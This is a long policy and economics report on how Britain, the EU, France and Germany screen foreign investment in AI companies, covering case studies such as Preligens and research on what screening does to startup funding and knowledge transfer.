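British officials decide whether to review an investment by looking first at what the company does, while American and Chinese officials look largely at where the investor comes from. A London pension fund that wants a large stake in certain British AI companies therefore needs the government's approval, just as a Beijing fund would.

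### Who needs approval in Britain

Britain's National Security and Investment Act took effect on January 4, 2022. Anyone buying a large stake in a company that does specified kinds of work in 17 areas of the economy must notify the government and get approval before completing the deal. The UK Government's consultation paper *National Security and Investment Act (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities) Regulations* (2025) lists AI as one of these areas, along with advanced robotics, computing hardware, data infrastructure, defence and quantum technologies.

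Under the *National Security and Investment Act 2021*, a buyer must notify the government when its share of a company's shares or votes rises above 25%, rises above 50%, or reaches 75%. It must also do so if it gains enough votes to pass or block any class of shareholder resolution. Mondaq's *The National Security And Investment Act 2021* notes that the law has no minimum turnover and no general exemption for small deals, so small companies are covered too.

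Suppose a British startup trains software to recognise vehicles in drone footage. A London venture fund buys 20% of it and takes a board seat, without having to notify anyone. Two years later the fund wants to buy another 10%, which would raise its stake to 30%, and it needs approval to do so. The same rules would apply to an American fund. Under CFIUS rules, by contrast, a foreign investor with 6% and an observer seat may have to file, but an American buyer never does.

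The British government can also "call in" a deal for review when nobody was required to report it. It can do so in any sector if it reasonably suspects a security risk and the buyer gains material influence over the company's policy. Material influence has no fixed minimum stake, so the London fund's first purchase could still face a review. The government must call in a deal within six months of learning about it and within five years of its completion.

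The call-in power also covers assets such as software and know-how. The government's first prohibition under the Act, in July 2022, stopped the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company.

The rules can also cover a foreign company that does the specified work in Britain. An investor who buys more than 25% of an American AI developer with a research laboratory in London may therefore need British approval.

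If a buyer completes a notifiable deal without approval, the deal is void, so the buyer never legally acquired the shares. This could be worse for a startup than a fine, because it may have already spent the money, the supposed shareholder may have voted on later decisions, and investors in the next round can't be sure who owns the company.

The buyer can ask the government to validate the deal afterwards. The government received 42 such applications in the year to March 2026, according to Baker McKenzie's *United Kingdom government publishes the fifth annual report* (2026). The Act also allows fines of up to £10 million or 5% of turnover, whichever is higher. But White & Case's *UK FDI* (2026) notes that the government has never fined anyone for a missed filing.

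### What counts as AI

The legal definition is in a set of regulations, *The National Security and Investment Act 2021 (Notifiable Acquisition)* (2021). AI is technology that enables people to program or train a device or software to do three things in pursuit of a specific objective:

- perceive environments through data
- interpret data with automated processing "designed to approximate cognitive abilities"
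- make recommendations, predictions or decisions

That describes much modern software, so the regulations also limit the duty by purpose. A company falls under the AI heading only if it researches AI, or develops or produces things that use AI, for one of three purposes: identifying or tracking objects, people or events; advanced robotics; or cyber security.

These purposes were written before ChatGPT was released and now fit the industry poorly. A small company whose cameras count shoppers may well be covered. A company that trains a language model to draft letters could argue that it isn't covered, although most leading developers also work on cyber security. Buyers have even notified the government about companies that only license someone else's AI.

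In July 2025 the UK government proposed dropping the three purposes from the definition. The new definition would cover companies that develop, produce or modify products using an AI system if that system isn't available to consumers, or if the aim is to create an AI system or change its capabilities or speed. It would also cover companies that test AI systems for safety, security or disinformation. The government expected the change to reduce notifications by between one and ten a year.

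Some of the 25 respondents on AI thought this was still too broad, and some wanted thresholds for computing power, like those in the American outbound rule. The UK government announced its decision in March 2026 in *National Security and Investment Act (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities) Regulations*. It will narrow the definition to companies that themselves create or modify AI systems, which excludes most companies that only use them, and will reconsider which kinds of testing to include. The announced changes don't include a computing threshold.

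The revision should reduce the number of filings, but it would also make clear that general-purpose developers are covered, because it would apply to any company that creates a large model, whatever the model is for. The 2021 definition applies until new legislation changes it, and the government had not yet put that legislation before Parliament in September 2026, according to Mondaq.

### How often Britain intervenes

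| | Year to March 2025 | Year to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Notifications in all areas | 1,143 | 1,324 |
| AI's rank among the areas | Fourth | Sixth |
| Deals called in | 56 | 60 |
| Called-in deals that involved AI | 21%, or about 12 | 7%, or about 4 |
| Final orders | 17 | 9 |

A final order imposes conditions on a deal or prohibits it. None of the nine final orders in the latest year was in the AI area, judging by the sectors Baker McKenzie lists. Eight imposed conditions. The only prohibition concerned a joint venture between a Chinese materials company and Versarien, a British graphene company, according to Goodwin's *UK National Security and Investment Regime* (2026).

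A&O Shearman's *Business as usual?* finds AI's drop in the rankings interesting because AI deals were growing fast at the time. Baker McKenzie suggests that shifts in the call-in figures may be early signs of the government's priorities. But a drop of eight AI cases is weak evidence of those priorities, because one or two unusual years could produce the same change, and a company that makes AI for the army may appear under defence as well as AI.

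Britain received 1,324 filings in the latest year, far more than other countries. France had 392 in 2024 and CFIUS had 325, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *Increase in ISU activity?*. The main reason is probably that British investors have to file too. They took part in 72% of the notifications officials accepted that year. If accepted notifications are typical, only about 370 filings had no British investor, which is close to the French and American totals.

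Nationality still matters once officials start reviewing. Chinese investors accounted for about 2% of accepted notifications but 30% of call-ins and three of the nine final orders. Goodwin says only that their share of accepted notifications was below 5%, which still leaves a large gap. British investors were involved in five final orders, but an investor can count under several countries, so these buyers were not necessarily all purely British. A British company with a Chinese owner, for example, might appear under both.

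For a deal without problems, the main burden is delay. Officials take a median of 11 working days to accept a compulsory notification and then have 30 working days to clear the deal or call it in, so a startup may wait about two months for its money. Cases that end in conditions take much longer. Baker McKenzie gives an average of 69 working days from call-in to the final order, while A&O Shearman gives a median of 97. Including the earlier stages, the total is between five and six and a half months.

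Few of these waits end in an intervention. Goodwin calculates that about 1.1% of deals ran into one, including four deals that the parties abandoned after a call-in. That is the lowest rate since the first full year of the Act. Goodwin suggests that the law may cover too many harmless deals, or that buyers may have stopped attempting risky ones. Both could be true, and the official figures can't distinguish between them because they leave out deals that buyers dropped before officials heard of them.

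### The EU's common rules

In the European Union, member states rather than the Union itself decide whether to approve or block foreign investments. Under a framework adopted in 2019 and in use since 2020, a state that reviews an investment informs the European Commission and the other member states. The other states can send comments, and the Commission can issue an opinion. The framework names AI among the technologies that a state may consider in its review, but it doesn't oblige any state to screen AI companies or to have a screening law at all.

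In 2026 the EU replaced this framework with a stricter one. The Parliament approved the revised regulation on May 19 and the Council, which represents national governments, adopted it on June 8, according to Baker McKenzie's *The revised EU FDI Screening Regulation* (2026). The regulation entered into force on July 16, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The New Foreign Investment Screening Regulation* (2026), but its rules apply only from January 17, 2028.

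From that date every member state must have a screening law, and foreign investors must get approval before making deals in a common list of sectors. The list includes military and dual-use goods, semiconductors, quantum technology, critical infrastructure and certain AI, according to Noerr's *European Parliament votes on new FDI Screening Regulation*. The regulation also harmonises review timelines. States have to share cases with each other only when the risks are high, according to the European Commission's *EU strengthens its foreign investment screening framework* (2026).

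The requirement to have a screening law will change little. According to Mondaq's *Update to the EU FDI Screening Regulation*, 26 of the 27 member states already had one when the EU institutions agreed on the revision, and the last, Cyprus, was due to follow in April 2026. The common list of sectors matters more, because a state can no longer leave any of them out.

The AI entry on the list is narrow. Noerr says it covers companies that research or develop AI systems "meeting specified criteria". Mondaq, summarising the Commission's announcements, says the rule focuses on general-purpose AI relevant to space or defence, using the definitions in the EU's AI Act. Under that law, a model is general-purpose if it can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks.

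A company that makes AI only for reading hospital scans would therefore fall outside the entry. A company that makes AI only for analysing satellite images might also fall outside it, even if its main customer is an army, because the product isn't general-purpose. The satellite-imaging company could still be covered as a maker of military or dual-use goods. For developers of large language models, the harder question is what "relevance" to defence means.

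This is only a minimum. Member states can keep or adopt wider rules, as Paul, Weiss' *The new EU FDI Screening Regulation* (2026) explains. They also keep the final decision, and A&O Shearman's *EU adopts mandatory foreign investment screening overhaul* (2026) expects substantial differences between countries to remain.

### How France and Germany differ

Both countries already screen AI companies, but they use different thresholds and have different ideas of which AI is dangerous.

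| | Buyers who need approval | Stake in a private AI company | AI covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | All, including British buyers | More than 25% of shares or votes | AI for identification and tracking, advanced robotics or cyber security |
| France | Foreign buyers | Control, or 25% of votes for buyers from outside the European Economic Area | Research on AI intended for sensitive activities |
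| Germany | Buyers from outside the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland | 20% of votes | AI usable for cyberattacks, impersonation to spread disinformation, or certain kinds of surveillance |

France lowers its threshold to 10% for companies listed on the French stock market, according to Debevoise's *French foreign investment prohibition of US deal* (2023). Dechert notes that a company or investor unsure whether a business is covered can ask the government for a binding opinion, which takes up to two months. A founder can therefore settle the question before a buyer appears, which is not easy under the American or Chinese rules.

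Germany's list of AI uses dates from 2021. Like the British one, it describes what a product can do rather than how powerful the underlying model is. Germany has a separate, stricter procedure for makers of military goods, which applies when any foreign buyer, including one from another EU country, acquires at least 10% of the votes.

French officials usually attach conditions rather than refuse a deal. Debevoise reports that in 2022 they examined 325 files, some of which were only queries about whether a business was covered, and authorised 131 investments in sensitive businesses. Refusals were very rare, but two that Debevoise discusses both involved American buyers, so France evidently doesn't always consider buyers from a military ally safe.

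### Preligens

Preligens, founded by two French engineers in 2016, faced this policy when its owners wanted to sell. Its software uses AI to find objects of interest in satellite images. Its important customers included the French military and, according to Le Journal de l'Aviation's *Safran veut se renforcer dans l'intelligence artificielle avec l'acquisition de Preligens* (2024), major intelligence agencies in NATO and allied countries. In 2023 the company had 220 employees and revenue of €28 million.

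The French investment firm Tikehau Capital invested in Preligens in November 2020. Preligens's revenue was then about €3 million and grew roughly tenfold under Tikehau, according to Funds Society's *Tikehau Capital completes the sale of its stake in Preligens to Safran*. An investor with that result normally looks for the highest bidder in any country.

Bruno Le Maire, then France's economy minister, confirmed that the government had barred a sale of Preligens to a foreign buyer, according to de Selding in *Satellite AI/data-analytics provider Preligens cannot be sold to non-EU investment fund*. On June 24, 2024, Safran, a partly state-owned French aerospace and defence group, entered exclusive talks to buy all of Preligens at a value of €220 million, and it later completed the purchase.

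Preligens's owners received nearly eight times its annual revenue, so the ban didn't ruin them. No one can judge whether the ban lowered the price without knowing what a foreign fund would have paid. Safran could also offer what an investment fund couldn't, including a place for the software in its own products and support for expansion in the United States.

The security case for excluding foreign buyers was stronger here than in most AI deals. A foreign owner of Preligens might learn what French intelligence officers look for in satellite images and which targets the software recognises badly. Selling to a French buyer removed that risk without special conditions. But only a few French companies can pay €220 million for a defence AI startup, and they will face little competition if the government always excludes foreigners.

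### Keeping companies without losing their investors

European governments have reason to worry about losing AI companies. Google bought DeepMind, a London startup, in 2014, long before the British Act, and DeepMind now develops Google's leading models. The Act might not have prevented that sale, because it allows intervention only for national security, and ministers might have struggled to explain why an American owner was a threat. They could perhaps have asked Google to keep certain work in Britain, a condition they have since used in other deals.

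Yet European AI developers also depend on American money. The American venture firms Lightspeed, Andreessen Horowitz and General Catalyst led the first three funding rounds of Mistral, France's best-known developer of language models. The third, in 2024, raised €600 million. A European company did not lead a larger round until September 2025, when the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML led one of €1.7 billion.

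The thresholds ease this conflict considerably. Mistral's €600 million round valued the company at about €5.8 billion, so the investors together got roughly a tenth of it. No single investor could have reached 25% in that round, or even Germany's 20%. Fast-growing companies typically sell small stakes for large sums, and a foreign fund can join such a round without approval unless British officials use their call-in power or the fund already holds a large stake.

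A sale of the whole company always crosses the thresholds, so European screening affects foreign venture investors mostly when they sell their stakes. They may still hesitate to invest if they expect a government to block the best buyers later. China's order against Meta raised the same concern among investors in Chinese startups. A Kiel study of European venture deals estimates how screening changes investment.

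It is hard to tell how much of the money is foreign. The UK Government's *Digital and technologies sector statistics* sort investors by the location of their head office, which was unknown in 731 deals in 2025. Those deals made up 57% of all share deals in the sector but only 21% of the money, so the gaps are mainly in small rounds. If every location were known, the statistics would still count a London fund as British even if most of its money came from American pension funds.

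Britain has become keener to protect strategic interests but is also under more pressure to attract foreign money, according to Goodwin's *Under Burnham, Investment Screening Remains Hard to Predict*, a commentary from the defence think tank RUSI. In July 2026, Andy Burnham's new government announced that it would move the screening unit from the Cabinet Office to the business department, where officials may give more weight to a startup's need for investors. But Goodwin thinks the government's interest in national resilience could also lead it to intervene more often.

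## Measured effects on technology transfer, funding, innovation and competition

Governments screen investment mainly to keep technical knowledge from leaving the country, and critics say this reduces funding for startups. Economists have tested for both effects, mostly with data on patents and funding rounds from before the AI boom.

### What foreign corporations learned from American startups

A knowledge spillover is know-how that passes from a company to its investor, or to the investor's country, without anyone paying for it. Akcigit and colleagues looked for spillovers from American startups to 344 foreign corporations that bought stakes in them between 1976 and 2015. The corporations came from 32 countries and backed 3,560 startups, about half of which had a patent. Japanese companies supplied a quarter of the money and Chinese companies much less, though the Chinese share was growing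 fast by the end of the period.

Patent offices sort inventions into classes by technology. For each class, the study compared a country's own patenting in the five years before and after its corporations first invested in an American startup working in that class. Because a country may invest in a field just as its own inventors are getting interested in it, the study also matched each class with another in which the same country had a similar record but had never invested. If patents rose from 50 to 60 a year in the first class and from 50 to 55 in the matched one, the study would attribute only five of the ten extra patents to the investment.

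After an investment, the country's patenting rose about 17% more than in the matched class, and its citations to earlier patents in that class rose about 31% more. The gain in patenting is smaller when counted in patents, at roughly 5 extra a year on an average of 51, or 9%. The 17% estimate gives a class with a handful of patents as much weight as one with hundreds.

The pattern fits the idea that investors were learning. Countries tended to invest in fields where they trailed the United States. Patenting rose by 23% in fields that draw heavily on academic research, where outsiders find it hard to catch up alone, and by 11% in the others. On the same measure, the increase was 49% for Chinese investors and 19% for the whole sample (the 17% above approximates the 19%). But the Chinese estimate rests on a small number of recent investments.

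It is harder to show that the stakes caused the increase. The two classes followed similar trends in the five years before an investment, which gives some support for a causal effect. The results were also similar when the study compared the same class in two countries, only one of which had invested. But corporations choose when to invest. A company entering a field may hire engineers, expand its laboratory and buy into a startup in the same year, and its patents would rise even if it learned nothing from the startup. Akcigit and colleagues had no outside event that changed foreign investment alone, and they call their results suggestive.

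The study also followed individual corporations. After a corporation invested, its chance of citing the startup's patents in a given year nearly doubled, from about 4% to just under 8%. This part of the study has no comparison group. Patents are also public, so a citation shows that the investor knew about the startup's work, but not that it obtained anything secret.

Investment treaties come closer to providing the missing outside event, because no single company decides when its government signs one. Paine and colleagues describe a study by Bian, Meier and Xu, who found that after two countries signed such a treaty, companies in the investor's country became more likely to cite, buy and adopt inventions from the other country. But governments may sign treaties when relations are also improving in other ways.

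Know-how flows towards American investors as well. In a paper last updated in October 2025, Qiu looked at foreign startups that received their first American venture money. Americans became 18% more likely to cite the patents these startups already had, while citations from other countries didn't change. The increase came mainly from American startups whose backers had previously invested alongside the new investor, and companies that were only nearby showed no effect. If Chinese investors' networks work the same way, an American startup's know-how could reach Chinese companies its investor has no stake in.

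### Biotechnology startups with a shared investor

A Chinese venture fund can own stakes in an American and a Chinese biotechnology startup that are working on the same kind of treatment. Paine's *Essays in Venture Capital and Corporate Finance* (2025) uses biotechnology as a case study of FIRRMA, the 2018 law on screening foreign investment. Paine and colleagues report her finding that, before the law, progress at an American startup tended to accompany progress at a Chinese startup with the same Chinese investor. After the law, this link weakened and the Chinese startups fell further behind.

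This evidence addresses officials' concerns more directly than patent counts do, because it can reflect unpublished know-how. For example, an investor on the American company's board would hear which approaches had failed. But nobody observed the know-how being passed on. The fund may have backed two companies in a promising field and given both the same good advice. That explanation accounts less well for the change after 2018, although relations between the two countries worsened in several ways around then.

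It also isn't clear how much of this was a security problem. A Chinese company that develops a cancer drug sooner is a commercial rival, and may help patients. Paine and colleagues accept that the research can't show the law prevented a transfer that would have harmed national security.

### Why American funding fell by more than the Chinese share

When the law was new, investors had to file with CFIUS before buying certain stakes in 27 listed industries, including biotechnology, chipmaking and telecommunications. Paine compared funding in the affected industries with funding in others. After the law, Chinese venture firms backed about 39% fewer startups in the affected industries, relative to the rest. The total number of startups in those industries that received venture money fell by about 10%.

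The second number is surprisingly large. Suppose an industry had 1,000 funding rounds a year before the law. Chinese investors took part in roughly 10% of rounds, so 100 of them. A 39% cut removes 39, and even if every one of those rounds then collapsed, the total would fall by only about 4%. In practice the direct loss should be smaller still, because most rounds have several investors and some would go ahead without the Chinese one. (The arithmetic is rough, since the 10% share counts rounds and the two declines count startups.)

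Much of the gap may come from American investors. Venture firms that had invested alongside Chinese ones cut their investment in American startups by about 29% relative to their investment abroad, and the firms that had co-invested most often cut back more. In the example, a 29% cut would explain the other 61 lost rounds only if these firms had been essential to about 210 of the 1,000 rounds. That is possible, but Paine and colleagues don't give the firms' actual share. The comparison with investment abroad also exaggerates the cut if firms moved deals overseas, because a deal that moves from Boston to London lowers the American figure and raises the foreign one.

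It may seem odd that an American firm would invest less because a Chinese partner has left, when it could take the whole deal for itself. There are several reasons why it might not:

- A startup usually needs more rounds later. If a likely backer of those rounds has gone, the first investor risks owning part of a company that runs out of money.
- Some Chinese investors brought more than money. American biotechnology startups with Chinese backers were 22% more likely to register drug trials in China, a large market that is hard to enter without help.
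- New investors can't easily tell whether a startup lost its old backer because of the law or because its work was going badly. Startups with earlier Chinese funding found it harder to raise another round, especially if a long time had passed since the last one.

Paine adds that venture investors specialise. A partner who knows software can't quickly judge a cancer drug, so investors from other industries are slow to fill a funding gap.

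The law covers all foreign investors, but the 39% counts only Chinese ones. If some Japanese or European funds also stayed away, simply to avoid the paperwork, their absence would account for part of the 10%. Disrupted partnerships probably explain part of it too, since firms with closer Chinese ties made larger cuts, but the published numbers don't show how much.

### Missing deals in Europe

European governments added screening rules at different times and for different sectors, so researchers have more to compare. *Investment Screening and Venture Capital* (Eichenauer, Köppl and Köppl-Turyna, 2025), a working paper from the Kiel Institute in Germany, combines the dates of these rules with a commercial database of venture deals. It counts the deals from each investor country into each European country, by sector and quarter.

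The study compares investment over time, across sectors and across countries. If Germany starts to screen investment in robotics, for example, the study measures how American investment in German robotics changed compared with American investment in other German sectors and with investment in robotics elsewhere. This should avoid counting a general slump in Germany, or a worldwide loss of interest in robots, as an effect of screening.

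| Type of cross-border deal | Estimated change after screening began |
|---|---|
| All deals | −21% |
| Later funding rounds | −37% |
| Seed and other very early rounds | No clear change |
| Deals with investors from OECD countries only | −18%, weak evidence |
| Deals with an investor from outside the OECD | −59% |

The OECD's members are mostly rich democracies, so the last two rows roughly separate allies from everyone else. The percentages in those rows are converted from the paper's coefficients. All of the estimates are imprecise; for example, the margin of error around the 21% runs from about 6% to 34%.

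Eichenauer and colleagues estimate from their main result that screening prevented about 2,000 deals between 2007 and 2022. Investors made 7,200 deals in screened sectors over that period, so the estimate implies a drop of about 22%. But the regressions behind it use only data from before 2020, because the pandemic disrupted venture investment. The number of screened combinations of countries and sectors quadrupled between 2020 and 2022, so the estimate assumes that investors reacted to the newer rules as they had to the older ones.

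Few of these deals can have disappeared because a government blocked them, since EU governments prohibited only about 1% of the deals they examined in 2022. Eichenauer and colleagues attribute most of the effect to legal costs and to uncertainty about what officials will want to examine. They give the example of Playbrush, a Viennese startup that made electronic toothbrushes for children. Its sale to a Japanese company in 2021 had to go through investment screening.

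The fall in later rounds fits this account. Later rounds in Europe often need foreign money because local funds are small, and investors at that stage are already thinking about whom they can sell to. Early investors have longer to wait before selling and usually buy smaller stakes, many of them below the screening thresholds.

The deals that remained were larger on average. A legal bill of €100,000 hardly matters in a €100 million round but could prevent a €2 million one, so small deals may have been the first to disappear. The very early rounds, which are the smallest, didn't clearly fall, which doesn't quite fit this explanation. Perhaps legal costs mattered most for the smaller deals among the later rounds.

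As a check, the study replaced each deal count with the count from five years earlier, before screening could have affected it. The apparent effect disappeared, which makes it less likely that governments had simply chosen to screen sectors already in decline. But the study doesn't show whether European investors replaced some of the lost foreign money, or how many of the missing deals would have been dangerous. A government might welcome the loss of most of the deals in the last row of the table.

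Screening seems to have a similar effect on takeovers. Eichenauer and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Eichenauer and Wang, which used a similar method and found that screening reduced foreign mergers and acquisitions in OECD and EU countries.

### Less inventive startups and suspended drug projects

Paine found that startups receiving a first round in the affected industries were less inventive on average after the 2018 law. This suggests that the startups that missed out on funding were not the weakest ones, whose loss need not have reduced innovation. She measured inventiveness using the text of startups' websites, because most startups have no patents when they first raise money.

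Paine and colleagues connect this to the risk of startups running out of money. An investor who doubts that a startup will find backers for later rounds has reason to choose a safe project over a daring one. The departure of Chinese investors doesn't directly explain the result, because the startups they had backed were no more or less inventive than others. Websites are a loose measure, though, because they contain startups' own descriptions of themselves.

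After the law, American biotechnology startups that had taken Chinese money were more likely than others to suspend drug projects or license them to another company. The effect was strongest where the Chinese investor had led the round, where regulators seldom approve that type of drug, and where the startup had no approved drug yet. A suspended project may be revived, and a licensed one may do better at a large company with money for trials. But a startup that licenses a project gives up much of the profit and lets the other company decide whether the work continues.

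Blocked takeovers may affect companies that were not involved in them. *Shielding or Stifling* (He, Huang and Jia, 2025) examines 2,118 young, venture-backed American companies from 2008 to 2017, before the new law applied. It uses news reports to identify 12 foreign acquisitions that the president blocked or the parties abandoned during a CFIUS investigation, then compares companies in the same sectors as those 12 targets with similar companies in other sensitive sectors.

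After the first blocked deal in a sector, companies there produced about 18% fewer patents for around three years. Patents in each company's main field fell by about 26%, and later inventors cited the remaining ones less often. The companies filed more patents in fields that were newer to them, but these were not immediately better. The researchers think the founders were reacting to the loss of possible buyers. If a foreign company can no longer buy a chip startup, chip technology is worth less to the people developing it.

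The 18% figure is probably less certain than it looks. The statistical tests treat more than 2,000 companies as largely separate cases, but all the companies in a sector experienced the same blocked deal, and only 14 sectors were affected. An unrelated downturn in two or three of those sectors could change the result considerably. However, the companies' patenting followed the same trend as the comparison group's before the blocked deals, which makes the study more credible.

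Screening can also protect managers. He and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Shi and Li suggesting that when foreigners find it harder to take over a company, its managers feel safer in their jobs and use research money less efficiently. This applies more to established companies than to startups, where founders often own much of the business and so have good reason to work hard.

### Who gains when foreign bidders leave

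When a government blocks a foreign bidder, domestic bidders can buy the startup for less. Suppose a foreign company would pay up to $300 million for a startup, and two domestic companies would pay up to $220 million and $180 million. The foreign company would win at just over $220 million, because it only has to beat the next-highest bidder. If the government blocks the foreign company, the stronger domestic company wins at just over $180 million, and the startup's owners receive about $40 million less.

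Share prices give some evidence of who benefits. Eichenauer and colleagues summarise a 2014 study by Connell and Huang of five foreign acquisitions that the American government prohibited. Shares in American competitors of the companies involved returned an average of 2% more than the wider market's movements would explain. Investors apparently expected the competitors to do better, perhaps because they would no longer face a rival with a rich foreign owner, or because the blocked bidder might try to buy one of them instead. Five cases are too few to separate these explanations, and one unusual case could shift the average.

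Frattaroli (2020), in the same summary, found that a French decree extending screening had the opposite effect, reducing the value of the companies it covered to their shareholders. He attributes this to a lower chance of receiving a takeover premium, the extra amount a buyer pays above the market price. If investors see a 10% chance of a takeover at a 30% premium, that chance adds about 3% to the share price, and a decree that halves the chance removes about half of that increase.

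The two results are compatible. A competitor can gain when the government blocks the sale of one rival, while a rule covering a whole sector makes every company in it harder to sell. Established companies with no plans to sell would then gain from screening at the expense of startups whose investors are counting on a buyer.

In AI, the most likely domestic buyers and investors are large technology companies, such as Tencent in the case of Manus. None of these studies measures how often such companies replace excluded foreigners. University of Texas at Austin's *startups lose innovative edge under corporate funding* (2021) describes research led by Francisco Polidoro, a management professor there, into startups that took money from established corporations. After the investment, the startups moved away from radical new technology and towards small improvements in areas where the corporation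 was already strong.

If this holds for AI, a startup that replaces a foreign venture fund with a domestic technology giant may become less of a threat to the giant. But the excluded investor is sometimes a large corporation too. A startup that replaced Samsung with Google would face much the same pressure from its new investor.

Public money is another possible substitute, but it has a poor record. Paine and colleagues cite a history of government venture programmes by the economist Josh Lerner, who found far more failures than successes. He blames slow procedures, officials who misunderstand startups, and politics that steers money to well-connected companies. China's AI industry isn't a clear counterexample. According to *China is turning away from a private-led system*, an opinion article in Science|Business, DeepSeek and five other well-known startups from Hangzhou benefited from Chinese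 innovation policy but didn't emerge through state investment funds.

### Akcigit's model and the price of security

None of these results shows whether the benefits of screening outweigh its harms, because that also depends on the value of the security it provides. Akcigit and colleagues try to estimate that value with a mathematical model of two countries that compete in many industries.

Each industry has one established company from each country, and one of them may be several steps ahead, with each step worth about 5.6% in productivity. Sometimes an entrepreneur in the leading country has an idea that would advance the frontier by another step. Investors at home fund some of these ideas. If they don't, the lagging foreign company may get a chance to fund the idea, and if it declines, the idea is abandoned.

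In the model, a foreign company that invests in a startup gets half of the startup's profits. It also receives useful know-how 10% more often than the usual average of once every two years, in line with the patent results. The company falls a step further behind at first, because it has just paid for its rival's improvement, but it has a better chance of catching up.

The company invests when its gain, G, exceeds the cost of investing, which varies at random between zero and some maximum, u. The probability that it invests is therefore G/u, as long as G is smaller than u. If G is 0.3 and u is 1, it invests 30% of the time. The government can raise u with more regulation or lower it with less. If it cut u to 0.5 and G stayed the same, the company would invest 60% of the time.

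More foreign investment means that fewer ideas die, but the leader's advantage wears away faster and some of the profits go abroad. There is also a security cost, which the startups and their investors ignore:

security cost = χ × Ω² × Y

Here Y is national output, Ω is the share of industries in which a foreign company has a stake in a domestic startup, and χ measures how dangerous those stakes are. In the version with the higher security cost, χ is 3.85 and the cost is 2.3% of output, which implies that Ω is about 7.7%. Because Ω is squared, doubling foreign companies' presence to 15.4% of industries would quadruple the cost to 9.2% of output.

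The best policy in the model depends on the value of χ. Akcigit and colleagues had no measure of the harm that foreign stakes do, so they used US spending on nuclear weapons in the decades after the Second World War as a proxy. Developing and deploying the weapons cost about 1.6% of GDP. At that level, the best policy in the model is to cut the barriers to foreign investment by 52%, because the extra startups are worth more than the added danger. Including maintenance and other costs brings the figure to about 2.3% of GDP, and at that level the best policy is to raise the barriers.

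Raising the estimated threat from startup stakes from 1.6% to 2.3% of GDP reverses the model's recommendation from lower barriers to higher ones. Akcigit and colleagues consider 2.3% a very high estimate and conclude that the United States should probably attract more foreign investment. When they varied two uncertain assumptions, the speed of ordinary spillovers and the investor's share of profits, the model still favoured lower barriers at 1.6%, though the size of the recommended cut changed sharply.

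People will disagree about whether AI is comparable to nuclear weapons. Someone who expects AI to decide the military balance, as nuclear weapons once did, can defend the higher figure, but those who see AI mostly as office software would choose a far lower one. The patent data can't settle this disagreement, because they measure how much know-how moves but not what a rival army could do with it.

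In the model, the government also applies the same level of restriction to all foreign investors. Real governments can screen deals case by case, so one that was good at spotting the dangerous deals could have more security and more foreign investment than is possible in the model. The European results suggest that investors don't trust officials to be that precise.

### How far the results apply to AI

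The data are old for the AI industry. Akcigit's investment data end in 2015, the American patent study ends in 2017, and the Kiel regressions stop before 2020. FIRRMA's original list of 27 industries, since replaced, also had no category for AI, so of two similar AI startups, one may have counted as affected and the other as part of the comparison group.

Patents are a weak measure of what an AI investor might learn, because a developer's most valuable know-how may be something it never patents, such as a way of preparing training data. Akcigit and colleagues defend using patents because software patents have become common, but a transfer of unpatented know-how would not appear in their data. Paine could compare drug companies because drugs pass through recognised stages of development. AI developers' published test scores are a less reliable basis for comparison, because developers choose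 which models to release and when.

The error could go in either direction. AI research draws heavily on academic work, and after an investment, foreign countries' patenting rose most in fields that do. But many developers publish their methods or even their models' weights, so a foreign competitor can learn from them without buying a stake. In Akcigit's model, an investment is worth less when know-how already spreads easily, and very little when the two companies' technology is nearly equal. Spillovers through investment would then be a smaller concern for developers that publish openly, and a larger one for a secretive developer that gives an investor technical access.

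The funding results probably overstate the damage to a typical AI startup, which should be able to replace a foreign investor more easily than the companies Paine studied. An American startup with no plans to sell in China is also hurt little by losing a Chinese partner's contacts there. The exceptions are companies more like those in the studies, such as startups that design AI chips or build robots. They need a lot of money for years before they sell much, and only specialists can judge their work, as with drugs or Kateeva's printers.

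The findings about selling a company seem the most likely to apply to AI startups, because their investors also need a buyer or a stock market listing. Even a startup that easily raises its first rounds could become less attractive to investors if the best bidders for the whole company are foreign.

Newer research hasn't yet tested these guesses. In a 2026 review, Paine and colleagues treat AI as a leading example of technology with both civilian and military uses, but they report no estimate for AI startups. The Kiel data include AI as a separate screened sector, but Eichenauer and colleagues leave differences between sectors for later work. The Kiel regressions also don't cover the current British and German rules on AI, which came too late to be included.

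## What investment restrictions control in AI development, and what they miss

Patent and funding data can't show who ends up owning AI companies or how those companies behave. The individual cases show a good deal about ownership but much less about behaviour.

### Who was excluded, and who paid instead

| Company | Excluded investor | When | Basis | Reason given | Who supplied the money instead |
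|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatientsLikeMe | iCarbonX (China) | Two years after it invested | CFIUS review | None | UnitedHealth |
| Rain AI | Prosperity7 (Saudi Arabia) | After it invested | CFIUS review | None | Grep VC, a Silicon Valley firm |
| Anthropic | Saudi buyers of FTX's shares | Before the sale | Company's own decision, reportedly | National security | An Abu Dhabi state company and others |
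| Preligens | Foreign buyers | Before the sale | French government decision | Probably its military work | Safran |
| Largest Chinese AI developers | American investors | Before investing | Published American rule | Keeping money and expertise from military-related technology | Founders, Chinese companies and state funds |
| Manus | Meta | Four months after the purchase | NDRC order under published rules | None | Founders and earlier backers, including Tencent |
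| Moonshot and StepFun | American investors without approval | Before investing | Informal guidance | Protecting sensitive technology, reportedly | Mainly Chinese companies and funds |
| SpaceX | Investors in mainland China and Hong Kong | At its stock market listing | Company's own decision, reportedly | Unclear | Other buyers of the shares |

SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, excluded investors from China from its June 2026 listing, according to five unnamed people cited in *China investors being shut out as some AI firms go public* (2026). OpenAI was likely to do the same. Such an exclusion covers only the initial sale, so it doesn't by itself stop these investors from buying the shares on the exchange later.

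In three of the cases, the investor had already put its money in. In American cases, the president also often acts late. Dechert's *CFIUS Annual Report 2026* (2026) notes that both presidential decisions on reviews begun in 2025 concerned deals that had already closed. An order at that stage can take away an investor's votes and future profits, but not what the investor has learned.

Governments gave general reasons for their rules but almost no explanation for decisions about particular companies. The guidance to Moonshot is the least clear case because the NDRC denies it. Its spokesperson Li Chao said in May 2026, "We have never required Chinese technology companies not to accept foreign investment," according to The Standard's *China does not make tech firms reject foreign investment, NDRC says*.

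The denial and Bloomberg's report could both be accurate. Bloomberg described a need for approval before taking American money, not a ban on all foreign money, and Li added that foreign investment must not harm China's security or interests. Founders would have learned little about the rule from either account.

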